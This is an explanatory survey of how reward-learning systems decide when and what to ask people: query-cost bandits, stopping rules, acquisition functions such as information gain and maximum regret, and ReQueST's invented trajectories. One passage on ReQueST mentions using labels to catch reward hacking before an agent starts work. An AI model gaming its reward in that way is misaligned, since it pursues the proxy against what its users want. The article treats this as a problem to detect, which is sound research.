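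Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end and must press a costly button to see what a coin is worth. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it doesn't see the reward, its estimate never changes and it keeps collecting the small coin. Ideally, the agent would press the button while learning, then collect the large coin without pressing it.

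Their own method regularly makes the agent try whatever it has tried least, including the button. This guarantees that the agent eventually learns the best behaviour, but the method does not compare the price of an answer with its value. Krueger and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling to choose actions and add a separate rule for when to ask.

### How fast the losses grow

Query costs also make worst-case regret grow faster with the number of rounds, n. It grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit, which puts the problem in the category theorists call "hard" rather than "easy".

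The reason is the cost of telling apart two options that are nearly equal. If their average rewards differ by Δ, it takes on the order of 1/Δ² answers to find out which is better, at a total cost of about c/Δ². The agent could instead pick one immediately, at the risk of losing Δ in every round, or nΔ in total. If Δ is large, finding out is cheap, and if Δ is tiny, being wrong is cheap. The worst case is where the two costs are equal:

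c/Δ² = nΔ, so Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the loss is about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

In an ordinary bandit, there is no query cost, and the agent loses only Δ each time it tests the worse option. It therefore loses about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ while finding out which option is better. This equals nΔ when Δ = 1/n^(1/2), so the loss is about n^(1/2). Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds and c = 1, the worst-case loss is about 464 with query costs and 100 without.

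Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023) that no algorithm can have a worst-case loss below c^(1/3) × n^(2/3), up to a constant factor. If the price of an answer rises eightfold, this unavoidable loss doubles. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini report in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) that other researchers had already proved matching limits of order n^(2/3) in 2014 for a related problem, in which the agent can pay to see the reward of any option, not only the one it chose.

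Many applications may be easier than the worst case. Baudry and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of n when the rewards come from an unchanging source and one option is clearly better than the rest. Under these conditions, the agent soon has enough evidence that it rarely needs to ask.

### Rules for stopping

Krueger and colleagues' *mind-changing cost heuristic* avoids the problem of looking only one answer ahead. It estimates m, the number of consecutive answers that would be needed to raise the second-best option's estimated average to that of the current favourite. The agent pays for an answer only if

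c × m < α × (expected regret from committing to the current favourite now),

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. When the condition fails, the agent stops asking and uses its favourite for all remaining rounds.

Two favourable answers would change the cleaning robot's choice, so m is 2. If it commits to A now, there is a 20% chance that it loses 0.5 in each of 100 uses, so the expected regret is 10. With α = 1, the robot asks if 2c < 10, that is, if each answer costs less than 5, although no plan for asking is worthwhile above about 2.7. The heuristic overvalues answers here because it compares their cost with all the regret that perfect knowledge would remove, while two noisy answers remove only part of it. A smaller α corrects for this, but the right value depends on the problem.

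Krueger and colleagues tested the mind-changing heuristic against three other methods on bandits with 10,000 rounds, at prices of 2 and 50 per answer. The first method estimated the value of several answers in advance, the second asked with probability 1/t in round t, and the third stopped asking once its underlying algorithm was selecting only one option. The heuristic never quite beat the best of them, but its performance depended less on the price. The second and third methods ignored the price, so they sometimes did badly.

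In another test with six options and a price of 2, the heuristic had slightly lower regret than a method that stopped asking at a time fixed in advance. The heuristic was also much less sensitive to its setting, which matters because a designer usually cannot repeat the whole process to find the best stopping time.

Tucker and colleagues proposed three other rules:

- *Fixed-N* buys a set number of answers at the start and none afterwards. The number grows as (n/c)^(2/3), so an eightfold increase in price reduces it to a quarter.
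- *Worth-it-Width* stops when one option is clearly best, or when the largest plausible difference between the options is so small that a mistake would cost less than finding out.
- *Delta Max Regret* keeps an upper limit on the regret the agent could still suffer, and buys an answer if it would lower this limit by more than c.

They compared these rules with the mind-changing heuristic on pairs of options, at a price of 1 and with up to 100,000 rounds. The mind-changing heuristic stopped earlier but committed to the worse option much more often. That did little harm when the options were nearly equal or few rounds remained, but Delta Max Regret did better when the differences were larger or the runs longer. Another test, at a price of 100, confirmed the reasoning behind Worth-it-Width, because the algorithm did considerably worse on nearly equal options without the rule for stopping when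 differences are small.

Stopping questions for good makes less sense when situations vary, because the agent may need help with an unusual case after it has learned the common ones. Tucker and colleagues tested this using records from an experiment in which Yahoo! put articles on its front page at random. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose one of 20 articles for a visitor, and seeing the result cost 0.01 or 0.1. Delta Max Regret did as well as a linear model given all the data for free. Fixed-N did poorly because it asked for more answers than it needed. The data were real, but the researchers chose the costs, and a website would normally see its visitors' reactions for free.

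### Asking in the right places

When a task takes several steps, the agent also has to decide which steps to ask about. Krueger and colleagues tested this in three small environments, with prices of 1 and 10 per answer and 4,096 attempts at each task. In the *chain*, ten states form a line and only the last one gives a reward. In the *long-Y*, the agent passes through a line of unavoidable states and then chooses between two final states, which are the only ones worth asking about. The third was a four-by-four grid with rewards only along its diagonal. In all three, the agent knew where its actions led but did not know the rewards.

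One group of methods estimated the value of information separately for each state. With E attempts remaining, the agent could ask about a state up to

N = k × E × (value of knowing the state's reward exactly, per attempt) / c

times, where k controls how eager it is to ask. A second group simulated the future under several simple policies, such as asking five or ten times in every state, and used the policy that did best. The baselines asked up to 25 times about each action, or up to the same total number overall. Krueger and colleagues had tuned the 25 by hand using earlier experiments, which is a real advantage, since someone training a system for the first time could not do this.

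In the long-Y, the value-of-information methods did better because they did not waste questions on unavoidable states. In the chain, they earned more reward than the methods that simulated policies, but they asked so many questions that they did worse after query costs were subtracted. The results in the grid were similar. The formula helps explain why these methods asked too many questions. The experiments used k = 1, and multiplying both sides by c shows that the agent can then query a state until the total cost equals the value of knowing its reward perfectly. An agent that reached this limit would gain nothing overall, even if the answers gave it perfect knowledge. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help.

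Never asking did remarkably well in the chain when answers cost 10. The task was hard to learn, but the agent's initial beliefs were somewhat optimistic, which probably led it to head for the end anyway. Never asking is a useful baseline for methods that ask questions, because a method can learn a great deal from the answers and still do worse. The experiments were small, and their authors warn against treating them as a rigorous ranking of the methods.

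Schulze and Evans tried to plan the questions more thoroughly. Their program, BAMCP++, simulates many possible futures, including ones in which the agent accepts a penalty to get an answer and then uses what it has learned. An earlier program, BAMCP, also simulated futures, but its simulated agents made poor use of the answers they got. Asking therefore looked pointless, so the real agent never asked and learned nothing. BAMCP++ lets the simulated agents learn as they go.

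On 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, with 0.5 deducted for each answer, BAMCP++ earned an average of 60.2. A baseline that asked about each action the first few times it took that action earned 55.7, and the mind-changing heuristic earned 48.5. The heuristic asked far too often unless Schulze and Evans tuned it for each kind of task.

The advantage disappeared on longer problems. On one ten-state task with 50 attempts, BAMCP++ earned 32.9, while the simple baseline earned 42.9. BAMCP++ always ran 200,000 simulations per decision, which covered a smaller share of the possible futures in a longer task. The tasks also suited the baseline, since all the rewards were about equally noisy and the same number of questions worked for most actions.

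### Stopping when answers carry too little information

A robot can avoid simulating the future by valuing an answer only for its information. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give each question a cost and subtract it from the number of bits the robot expects to learn about the person's reward function. The robot asks the question with the largest difference and stops when every difference is negative. The cost can reflect how long a question takes to answer or how hard it is to understand.

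Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a robot that wants to maximise information minus cost. Their proof depends on diminishing returns. The value of information does not always have diminishing returns, but *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that the expected number of bits does when the answers are independent given what the agent is trying to learn. For the cleaning robot, the first answer carries 0.12 bits and the second carries 0.10 on average. If the first answer is not worth its cost in bits, a second will not usually change that.

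However, the proof compares stopping only with sequences of questions chosen in advance. A robot that decides after each answer whether to continue can sometimes do better. After a favourable first answer, the cleaning robot's second answer carries 0.19 bits, more than the first. Suppose each question costs the equivalent of 0.13 bits. Under the stopping rule, the robot doesn't ask. But if it asks once and continues only after a favourable answer, it expects to gain 0.188 bits at a cost of 0.176. So the rule is not always optimal, although the loss here is only about 0.012 bits.

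A more serious limitation is that bits do not measure how much an answer improves the robot's behaviour. For example, the robot could ask a different question about method B, where users who like B say so 20% of the time and otherwise express no opinion, and users who dislike B never say they like it. The answer carries only 0.10 bits, less than the first answer to the original question, which is worth nothing on its own. But in the 4% of cases where the user says they like B, the robot can switch with certainty and gain 50, so the answer to the new question is worth 2 on average.

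Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and reaching with a robot arm. They set the cost of a question using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. The robot stopped asking questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The results were similar when every question had the same cost.

This test shows that the rule can find the right stopping point once the cost is known, but it does not show how to set the cost. The researchers set it based on when the robot's estimates of the simulated users' preferences levelled off, not on what anyone's time was worth. Real people can also object to burdens that the formula leaves out. In one of the paper's studies with a physical robot, which used a different way of choosing questions, several of the 15 participants complained about waiting about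 45 seconds for the system to generate each question.

### Putting money and information on one scale

All these rules compare the benefit of an answer with its price, so both must be in the same units. This is easiest when the reward is already money or can be converted into it. Suppose the cleaning robot's user, if they like method B, would pay 20 cents per cleaning to get it instead of A. The difference in reward is 0.5, so one unit of reward is worth 40 cents. The most the robot should pay per answer, 2.7 units of reward, is then about $1.08. It should be willing to buy a comparison at 70 cents, the top of the range for trained annotators, but not a programmer's judgement with reasons at €2.50.

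The acceptable price also rises with the number of times the system will use what it learns. If the robot were going to clean 1,000 times instead of 100, each answer would be worth up to $10.80. A company whose chatbot serves millions of people can justify much more expensive answers than the owner of one robot can, provided the answers apply to all those people.

Rewards learned from comparisons don't come with such a conversion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two options determines how often a person would pick the one with the higher reward, but not how much the improvement is worth to them. For example, a person may consistently prefer one greeting to another but be unwilling to pay anything to get it.

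*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay to get one response instead of another. The reward model learns to predict these sums, so a difference in reward is an amount of money and can be compared with the price of a label. The sums are also meant to be comparable between prompts, so a large improvement on one prompt can outweigh several small improvements on others. But how much someone will pay also depends on how much money they have, and naming a sum may be harder than choosing between two responses.

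When the person answering is also the user, the main cost is their attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge an agent one unit for each optional question, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary. They then define a user's overall benefit as

task reward − λ × attention cost,

where λ is the reward that the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. A language model judges how readable and necessary the questions are. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

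Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. The table shows task reward and attention cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rule for asking | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Ask if the expected information exceeds a threshold | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| At most one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |

The threshold rule, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, did worse on both measures than setting no limit on questions. This may be partly because it estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs instead of how much it would improve the result. A cap on the number of questions more than halved the demand on the user's attention but lowered the task reward by 4.7 points.

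The cap saves 15.8 points of attention but reduces reward by 4.7 points, so it benefits anyone who values a point of attention at more than about 0.3 points of reward. Zhang and colleagues report such break-even values because λ differs between people and the agent does not know it in advance. Someone may welcome ten questions when booking a holiday but find them annoying when ordering milk.

A designer who cannot say how much reward a person's attention is worth can still set a label budget. Baudry and colleagues point out that information is a separate resource under a budget, while a query cost puts learning and performance "on the same scale". With a budget, the system only has to rank its possible questions, not weigh answers against rewards. But a system that always uses its full budget of 500 labels will request the last 200 even if the first 300 were enough to determine what it should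 do.

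## Which question should the system ask next?

Most systems that can ask only a fixed number of questions choose each one with an *acquisition function*, a score that estimates how useful the answer to each possible question would be. The system asks the question with the highest score, updates its estimate of the reward function and scores the possible questions again. Nearly all methods plan only one question ahead, because planning a whole sequence takes too much computation.

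### Scoring a question by its predicted answers

To score questions, the system needs a representation of its uncertainty, usually a list of possible reward functions, each with a probability. Suppose the cleaning robot has three equally likely hypotheses about its user. Two describe a careful user who wants the rug kept clean, and differ only in whether the robot should clean stairs from the top or the bottom. The third describes a hurried user who doesn't care about the rug or the stairs.

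The robot can ask whether the user prefers a detour around the rug or a shortcut across it. The user has a 90% chance of picking the detour under both careful hypotheses and a 10% chance under the hurried one. Or the robot can show two identical paths, where each answer has a 50% chance under all three hypotheses.

After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that answer would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the user picks the detour, the two careful hypotheses each rise from 33% to 47%, and the hurried one falls to 5%. If the robot shows identical paths, all three hypotheses stay at 33% whichever one the user picks.

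The simplest score is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of the predictions:

disagreement = √( average of (pₖ − p̄)² ),

where pₖ is the chance of the first answer according to hypothesis k, and p̄ is the average of these chances. It is 0.38 for the detour question and 0 for the identical paths. This score suits neural networks, which have too many possible settings to list. The system instead trains several networks on the same labels from different random starting points, and treats each network as a hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of video clips this way in 2017.

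*Volume removal*, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measures how much probability an answer takes away from the hypotheses before rescaling. For a comparison, the score is the amount that the less effective of the two answers would remove:

volume removed = min(p̄, 1 − p̄).

Sadigh and colleagues' method searches for two new trajectories that maximise the score and that the car or robot could physically carry out, rather than picking from a list of recorded behaviours. In driving simulations, it approached the true reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not create them.

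But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified a flaw in volume removal in *Asking Easy Questions*. The score is highest when p̄ is 50%, and two identical options always give 50%. In the example, either answer about the identical paths halves the probability of all three hypotheses, so the question removes a volume of 0.5, the maximum. Rescaling then restores every hypothesis to 33%, so the robot learns nothing. The detour question would teach the robot something, but it scores only 0.37.

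Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options is always among the highest-scoring questions under volume removal. They concluded that the method had worked in practice because the highest-scoring question is hard to find. The search usually stops at a question that scores higher only than similar ones, and that question may be more informative than the one with the highest score.

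### Information gain

*Information gain* avoids this flaw by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer that has probability p. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew which hypothesis was true. For the identical paths, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the detour question, p̄ is 63%, so the first term is 0.95 bits. The user is 90% predictable, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.48 bits.

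The table adds two more questions to show how the scores differ.

| Chance of the first answer under the three hypotheses | Disagreement | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 65%, 65%, 35% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 100%, 100%, 70% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Scoring questions by disagreement also rejects the identical paths, but it can give two questions the same score when one carries three times as much information as the other. If three hypotheses give an answer probabilities of 100%, 100% and 70%, the other answer would rule out two of them at once. Probabilities of 65%, 65% and 35% get the same score, but either answer could easily be a mistake, so the system would learn less from it.

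Information gain therefore favours questions that people can answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move when reaching for a plate, where the user's favourite speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second splits this range in half, but few people could tell the two speeds apart. If the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the user's favourite speed, this question yields about 0.007 bits under the Bradley-Terry model. Asking about 2.5 or 7.5 also splits the range in half but yields about 0.74 bits, a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

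If people never made mistakes, volume removal and information gain would rank questions in the same order, because both would score a question higher the closer it came to splitting the hypotheses in half.

### How the two scores did with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car near another car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. For each task, they created 100 simulated users with random reward functions, who answered according to the Bradley-Terry model. On every task, the system learned the users' reward functions faster when it chose questions by information gain.

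In half of the runs, the users could also answer "about equal". The model for this option has a threshold, δ, below which differences are hard to notice:

P(prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A))),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(prefers A) × P(prefers B).

With δ = 1, as in the experiments, a user who sees two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time. If one option is better by 2 points, the user picks it 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22% and picks the worse option 5%. A user who had to choose would pick the worse option 12% of the time.

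The table shows the average number of wrong answers per simulated user and, for the runs that allowed "about equal" answers, the average number of those.

| Task | Wrong, forced choice: information gain | Wrong, forced choice: volume removal | Wrong / "about equal": information gain | Wrong / "about equal": volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
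| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Reaching | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

When users had to choose, information gain reduced wrong answers by 31% to 53% compared with volume removal. It produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so the difference is due more to volume removal's questions being hard than to information gain's being easy.

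The "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further and sped up learning under both scores. Part of the benefit came from the information in these answers. When the system discarded them, it learned more slowly on three of the four tasks, with little change on the control problem. The option still helped when each simulated user had a different threshold that the system did not know.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real, single-armed Fetch robot. They had to choose one of two options in every question. They first ranked the task's features, such as speed, which the researchers hoped would make their answers more consistent. For each task, each person then answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen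 each question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, and significantly more of them than information gain did in driving and tossing. At the end of these two tasks, people watched one behaviour based on each of the two learned reward functions, and significantly preferred the one from information gain. (The researchers left the real robot out of this last test because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.)

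The ratings from people agree with the simulations, though the groups were small. The study included no randomly chosen questions, so it does not show how much either score would save over asking at random. The best evidence on that so far is the driving simulation by Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, in which information gain did better than random choice.

It is also unclear how close these methods come to the best possible sequence of questions. The 2019 paper gave a proof that choosing one question at a time by information gain is nearly optimal. But in their longer 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues wrote that information gain has no such guarantee, because its returns do not always diminish when each question depends on earlier answers. The cleaning robot's questions about method B were an example. Volume removal has a guarantee, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, so we can infer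 little from it about how much the system learns.

### Asking only about what changes behaviour

Information gain gives equal weight to every uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose the robot has asked about the detour and the user has chosen it. The two careful hypotheses now have a probability of 47% each. The robot will next ask how to clean stairs, even if the house has none, because the answer would separate these two hypotheses. That question would yield 0.50 bits, while repeating the detour question would yield only 0.12.

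Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, score questions by how badly the robot would behave if it confused one hypothesis with another. For each pair of hypotheses a and b, the robot works out the best behaviour under each, A and B. It then shows the user the pair of behaviours with the highest value of

P(a) × P(b) × { [rₐ(A) − rₐ(B)] + [r_b(B) − r_b(A)] }.

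The first bracket is the reward a type a user would lose if the robot did B, and the second is the reward a type b user would lose if it did A. The paper mostly uses ratios of costs, but the idea is the same. Each hypothesis has a probability of 1/3 before any questions are asked. A 90% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of 2.2, so a pair with one careful and one hurried hypothesis scores 1/9 × 4.4 ≈ 0.49. The pair of careful hypotheses scores zero, because both lead to the same behaviour in a house without stairs.

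Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain on three tasks, using 200 runs of ten questions. In a driving task with four features, both methods led to equally good driving, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. In a second driving task with more features, maximum regret led to driving close to the best possible in three quarters of the runs after eight questions. With information gain, the driving after ten questions was still about 5% worse than the best in the median run, and at least 20% worse in a quarter of the runs. In the third task, a mobile robot had to travel through a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain's average error was still about 15% after eight.

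Maximum regret's questions were also easier for the simulated users, who picked the better option 94% of the time in the basic driving task, compared with 84% for information gain. Maximum regret compares behaviours that are each best for someone, so one of them usually suits the user much better than the other. In the building, users answered 99% of both methods' questions correctly. Wilde and colleagues did not test their method on people.

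They also tested whether good behaviour during training predicts good behaviour elsewhere. When they moved the other car, the driving error in the original setting had a correlation of 0.92 with the driving error in the new settings, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. In the building, neither error predicted performance on new routes, because a robot that has learned which areas to avoid on one route has learned little about areas it never needed to cross.

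*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, by Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), lets the designer specify which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(a, b) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave in the situations where the robot will work. The score of a question is

Σ over answers of { average of P(answer | a) × P(answer | b) × f(a, b) } / { average of P(answer | a) },

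where the averages are over hypotheses a and b drawn independently from the robot's current probabilities. The result is how similar two hypotheses drawn at random are expected to be after the answer.

For the cleaning robot, let f be 1 if two hypotheses lead to the same path and 0 otherwise. At the start, two hypotheses drawn at random agree on the path 56% of the time. The detour question is expected to raise this to 83%. The stairs question would leave it at 56%, although it would provide 0.35 bits of information. After the user has chosen the detour once, agreement is 90%. Repeating the detour question would raise it to 93% and the stairs question would not change it, so the robot asks about the detour again. If the user might move to a house with stairs, the designer can include stairs in f.

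Ellis and colleagues tested several versions of f, all with simulated users who gave the right answer about 95% of the time. One version measured how well each reward function predicted the choices that the other implied, and another compared how they ranked a set of behaviours. The three experiments involved learning a reward in one setting for use in another:

- In artificial data with 15 features, ten of the features varied differently in the second setting.
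- In a simulation of feeding a patient, the system learned where to hold the spoon by asking about one model of robot arm, and the researchers then tested the result on another.
- In a writing task, the system learned to judge the quality of comments from a Reddit forum about pets' health and then had to judge comments about philosophy.

The new scores beat information gain in all three experiments. But they were compared only with information gain, and each experiment measured success with the same kinds of similarity that the new scores aim to maximise, which favours them. In the writing task, the version of f that predicts choices did better than the one that compares rankings, even when success was measured by rankings, so the f that matches the measure of success isn't always the best choice.

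These methods avoid wasted questions but require the designer to know more. Maximum regret requires computing the best behaviour for every hypothesis it considers. This is easy for a robot on a map but can be very slow for other tasks. Ellis and colleagues' method avoids this computation but needs realistic examples of the situations the system will face. They list its use with large neural networks as future work.

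### What choosing a question costs

Choosing each question also takes computing time, which keeps the person waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, tried to reduce this delay by choosing several questions at once. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a post about that work, gives the average time to create a question by volume removal, one at a time or in batches of ten.

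| Simulated task | One at a time (seconds) | In batches (seconds per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.5 |
| Driving up a hill | 96 | 3.8 |
| Tossing | 149 | 3.9 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 | 4.1 |
| Swimming | 189 | 4.1 |

The batch times are for the best of the four methods tested. At *PlaylistEval*'s pay rate of $8.23 an hour, paying a worker to wait 189 seconds costs 43 cents, about five times the price of a label for a short comment. A well-chosen question can therefore cost more than several random ones if the system takes too long to choose it.

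Batches can be repetitive because the system has to choose all ten questions before it sees any answers, and the ten with the highest scores are often nearly the same. If the cleaning robot puts the detour question in a batch twice, the first copy adds 0.48 bits on average and the second adds 0.20. The stairs question would add 0.35 in place of the second copy.

Stanford ILIAD describes several ways to avoid asking similar questions, all starting from a shortlist of high-scoring questions. One method groups similar questions and asks the most typical one from each group. A variation first discards all but the most extreme questions. The most successful method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the list and removes the one with the lower score until ten remain. In a simulated control problem, all three methods learned significantly faster than asking the ten highest-scoring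 questions.

A system usually learns less per question from a batch, even a varied one, than it would if it could react to every answer. The post suggests starting with small batches and making them larger later, because the system knows least at the beginning. Another shortcut is to create many candidate questions in advance. *Asking Easy Questions* used 500,000 randomly generated pairs of trajectories, so the system only had to score the pairs on that list to choose a question.

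A third difficulty is that every score depends on the system's estimate of its uncertainty, which is least reliable at the start. If several networks trained on the same few labels make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero, so the score gives no reason to ask. Choosing questions at random avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the estimate.

Starting with a demonstration can help. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without one learned from 20 to 35, depending on the task. They also proved that, if demonstrations follow the assumed model, collecting them before asking questions chosen by information gain is never worse than collecting them afterwards. But for the robot arm, which is hard to steer well, three demonstrations were worse than one. The poor demonstrations made the robot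 more certain of weights that were further from the truth, and correcting those weights through questions then took longer.

### When people answer differently from the model

The scores also depend on a model of how people answer. Suppose the cleaning robot's user is careful but picks the shortcut by mistake. If the robot assumes that answers are 90% reliable, the combined probability of the careful hypotheses falls from 67% to 18%. If it assumes 75%, the probability falls only to 40%, and later answers can correct the mistake more quickly. If it assumes that people never make mistakes, the probability falls to zero and no later answer can restore it.

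*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) presents a method that discards reward functions when answers contradict them. The method considers the answers in each batch together and discards functions more cautiously, so that a few wrong answers do not eliminate the true one. In the paper's experiments, it did about as well as existing methods or better when all answers were correct, and much better when many were wrong.

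To choose questions by information gain, the system needs an accurate estimate of how reliably people answer, just as it does to learn from their answers. If the three hypotheses predict that users will pick the detour 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, but real users of these types would pick it 60%, 60% and 40% of the time, the answer carries 0.03 bits of information. The robot would calculate 0.48 bits and still rate the question as excellent. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. They show how a system can learn a person's reliability and threshold for "about equal" along with the reward function, though this requires more computation.

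Maximum regret may be less sensitive to such errors because it compares behaviours that differ greatly in reward. Wilde and colleagues assumed that every answer was 85% reliable, however similar the options were. This assumption was wrong, because their simulated users followed the Bradley-Terry model, but the method still did well. This was a mild test, since a real person may also care about something that isn't among the features, in which case no hypothesis on the list is true.

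All these models also treat each answer as independent of the earlier questions, but people may use those questions to try to work out what the robot is learning. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey warn in *Here's What I've Learned* that questions chosen only for their information can seem arbitrary and misleading. For example, a robot that has already learned to avoid the rug might show two paths across it to find out what speed the user likes. The user could reasonably conclude that the robot has ignored the earlier answers, and choose the path that touches less of the rug. The robot would then record a speed preference that the user never expressed.

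## Can a system ask about situations that never happened?

A system that asks only about recorded behaviour cannot ask about anything its agent has not yet done. Suppose the cleaning robot has never been near the top of a staircase. None of its recordings shows a fall, so an acquisition function has no fall to select, and the reward model's estimate of how bad one would be is only a guess. The robot could get a recording by falling downstairs, but the question would then come too late to prevent the fall. An agent that learns by trial and error normally finds out which states are unsafe by entering them, which researchers call the problem of *safe exploration*.

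Sadigh and colleagues could compute new trajectories to ask about because they had equations for how the car moves. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, removed the need for such equations. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), learns from recordings how the environment works and then invents behaviours to ask about. A robot can learn that falling downstairs is bad by showing a person an imagined fall and asking about it.

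### How ReQueST invents a question

ReQueST starts with two learned models. A *generative model* produces plausible starting situations, and a *dynamics model* predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. Both can learn from recordings without rewards, such as random movements or safe demonstrations. The method then repeats three steps:

1. The system searches for imagined trajectories that maximise one of four scores.
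2. A person labels every step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The system refits an ensemble of reward models to all the labels so far.

When the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts work. It uses the dynamics model to simulate many sequences of actions, carries out the beginning of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

The search in step 1 begins with a sequence of actions. The system predicts where they lead and calculates the score. Because the models are neural networks, the system can also calculate how a small change in each action would change the score. It adjusts the actions to raise the score, then repeats the process.

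Each of the four scores looks for a different gap in the reward model:

- *Uncertainty* is ensemble disagreement. It leads to behaviour for which the networks predict different labels.
- *High predicted reward* leads to behaviour that the agent would seek out once it started work. If the person labels this behaviour as bad, the system has corrected a case of reward hacking before it happened. This score can find mistakes that all the networks share, which disagreement cannot.
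- *Low predicted reward* leads to behaviour that the model rates as bad. The labels provide examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary recordings, and also reveal harmless states that the agent would avoid for no reason.
- *Novelty* leads to trajectories unlike those the person has already labelled. It ignores the predicted rewards, so it still works when these are poor.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes the clips that the four scores produced in a car-racing game after training. In clips that maximised uncertainty, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. In clips that maximised predicted reward, it followed the road around a bend, and in clips that minimised predicted reward, it left the road as quickly as possible. In clips that maximised novelty, it stood still. A label for standing still is probably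 not very useful, even though the behaviour may be unusual for a racing car. Which scores were useful depended on the task and on how many labels the system already had.

### Realistic or informative

A search for uncertainty can easily end in nonsense, because networks often disagree about images that resemble nothing in their training data. ReQueST therefore maximises

score(τ) + λ × log p(τ),

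where τ is an imagined trajectory, p(τ) is its probability under the learned models, and λ is a number that the designer chooses. A large λ keeps the questions realistic, and a small one lets the system pursue the score into unlikely situations.

Suppose the cleaning robot is choosing between three imagined scenes. The table shows invented values for each scene's uncertainty and probability, along with its total for three settings of λ, calculated with natural logarithms.

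| Imagined scene | Uncertainty | Probability | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| Driving towards a sleeping cat | 0.6 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.78 |
| A floor that melts into the wall | 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 0.90 | −0.14 | −3.24 |

With λ = 0, the robot asks about the melting floor, which a person cannot judge. With λ = 0.2, it asks about the table, where it can already predict the answer. It asks about the cat only if λ is between about 0.02 and 0.11. A designer has to find this range by experiment, and Leike and Reddy report that the best setting varied between tasks.

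The probabilities also come from models trained on the recordings. If cats rarely appear in them, the models will give the scene a very low probability and will likely draw the cat badly. The term that keeps questions realistic therefore makes the system less likely to ask about rare events, which are the reason for inventing questions.

### The tests with simulated users

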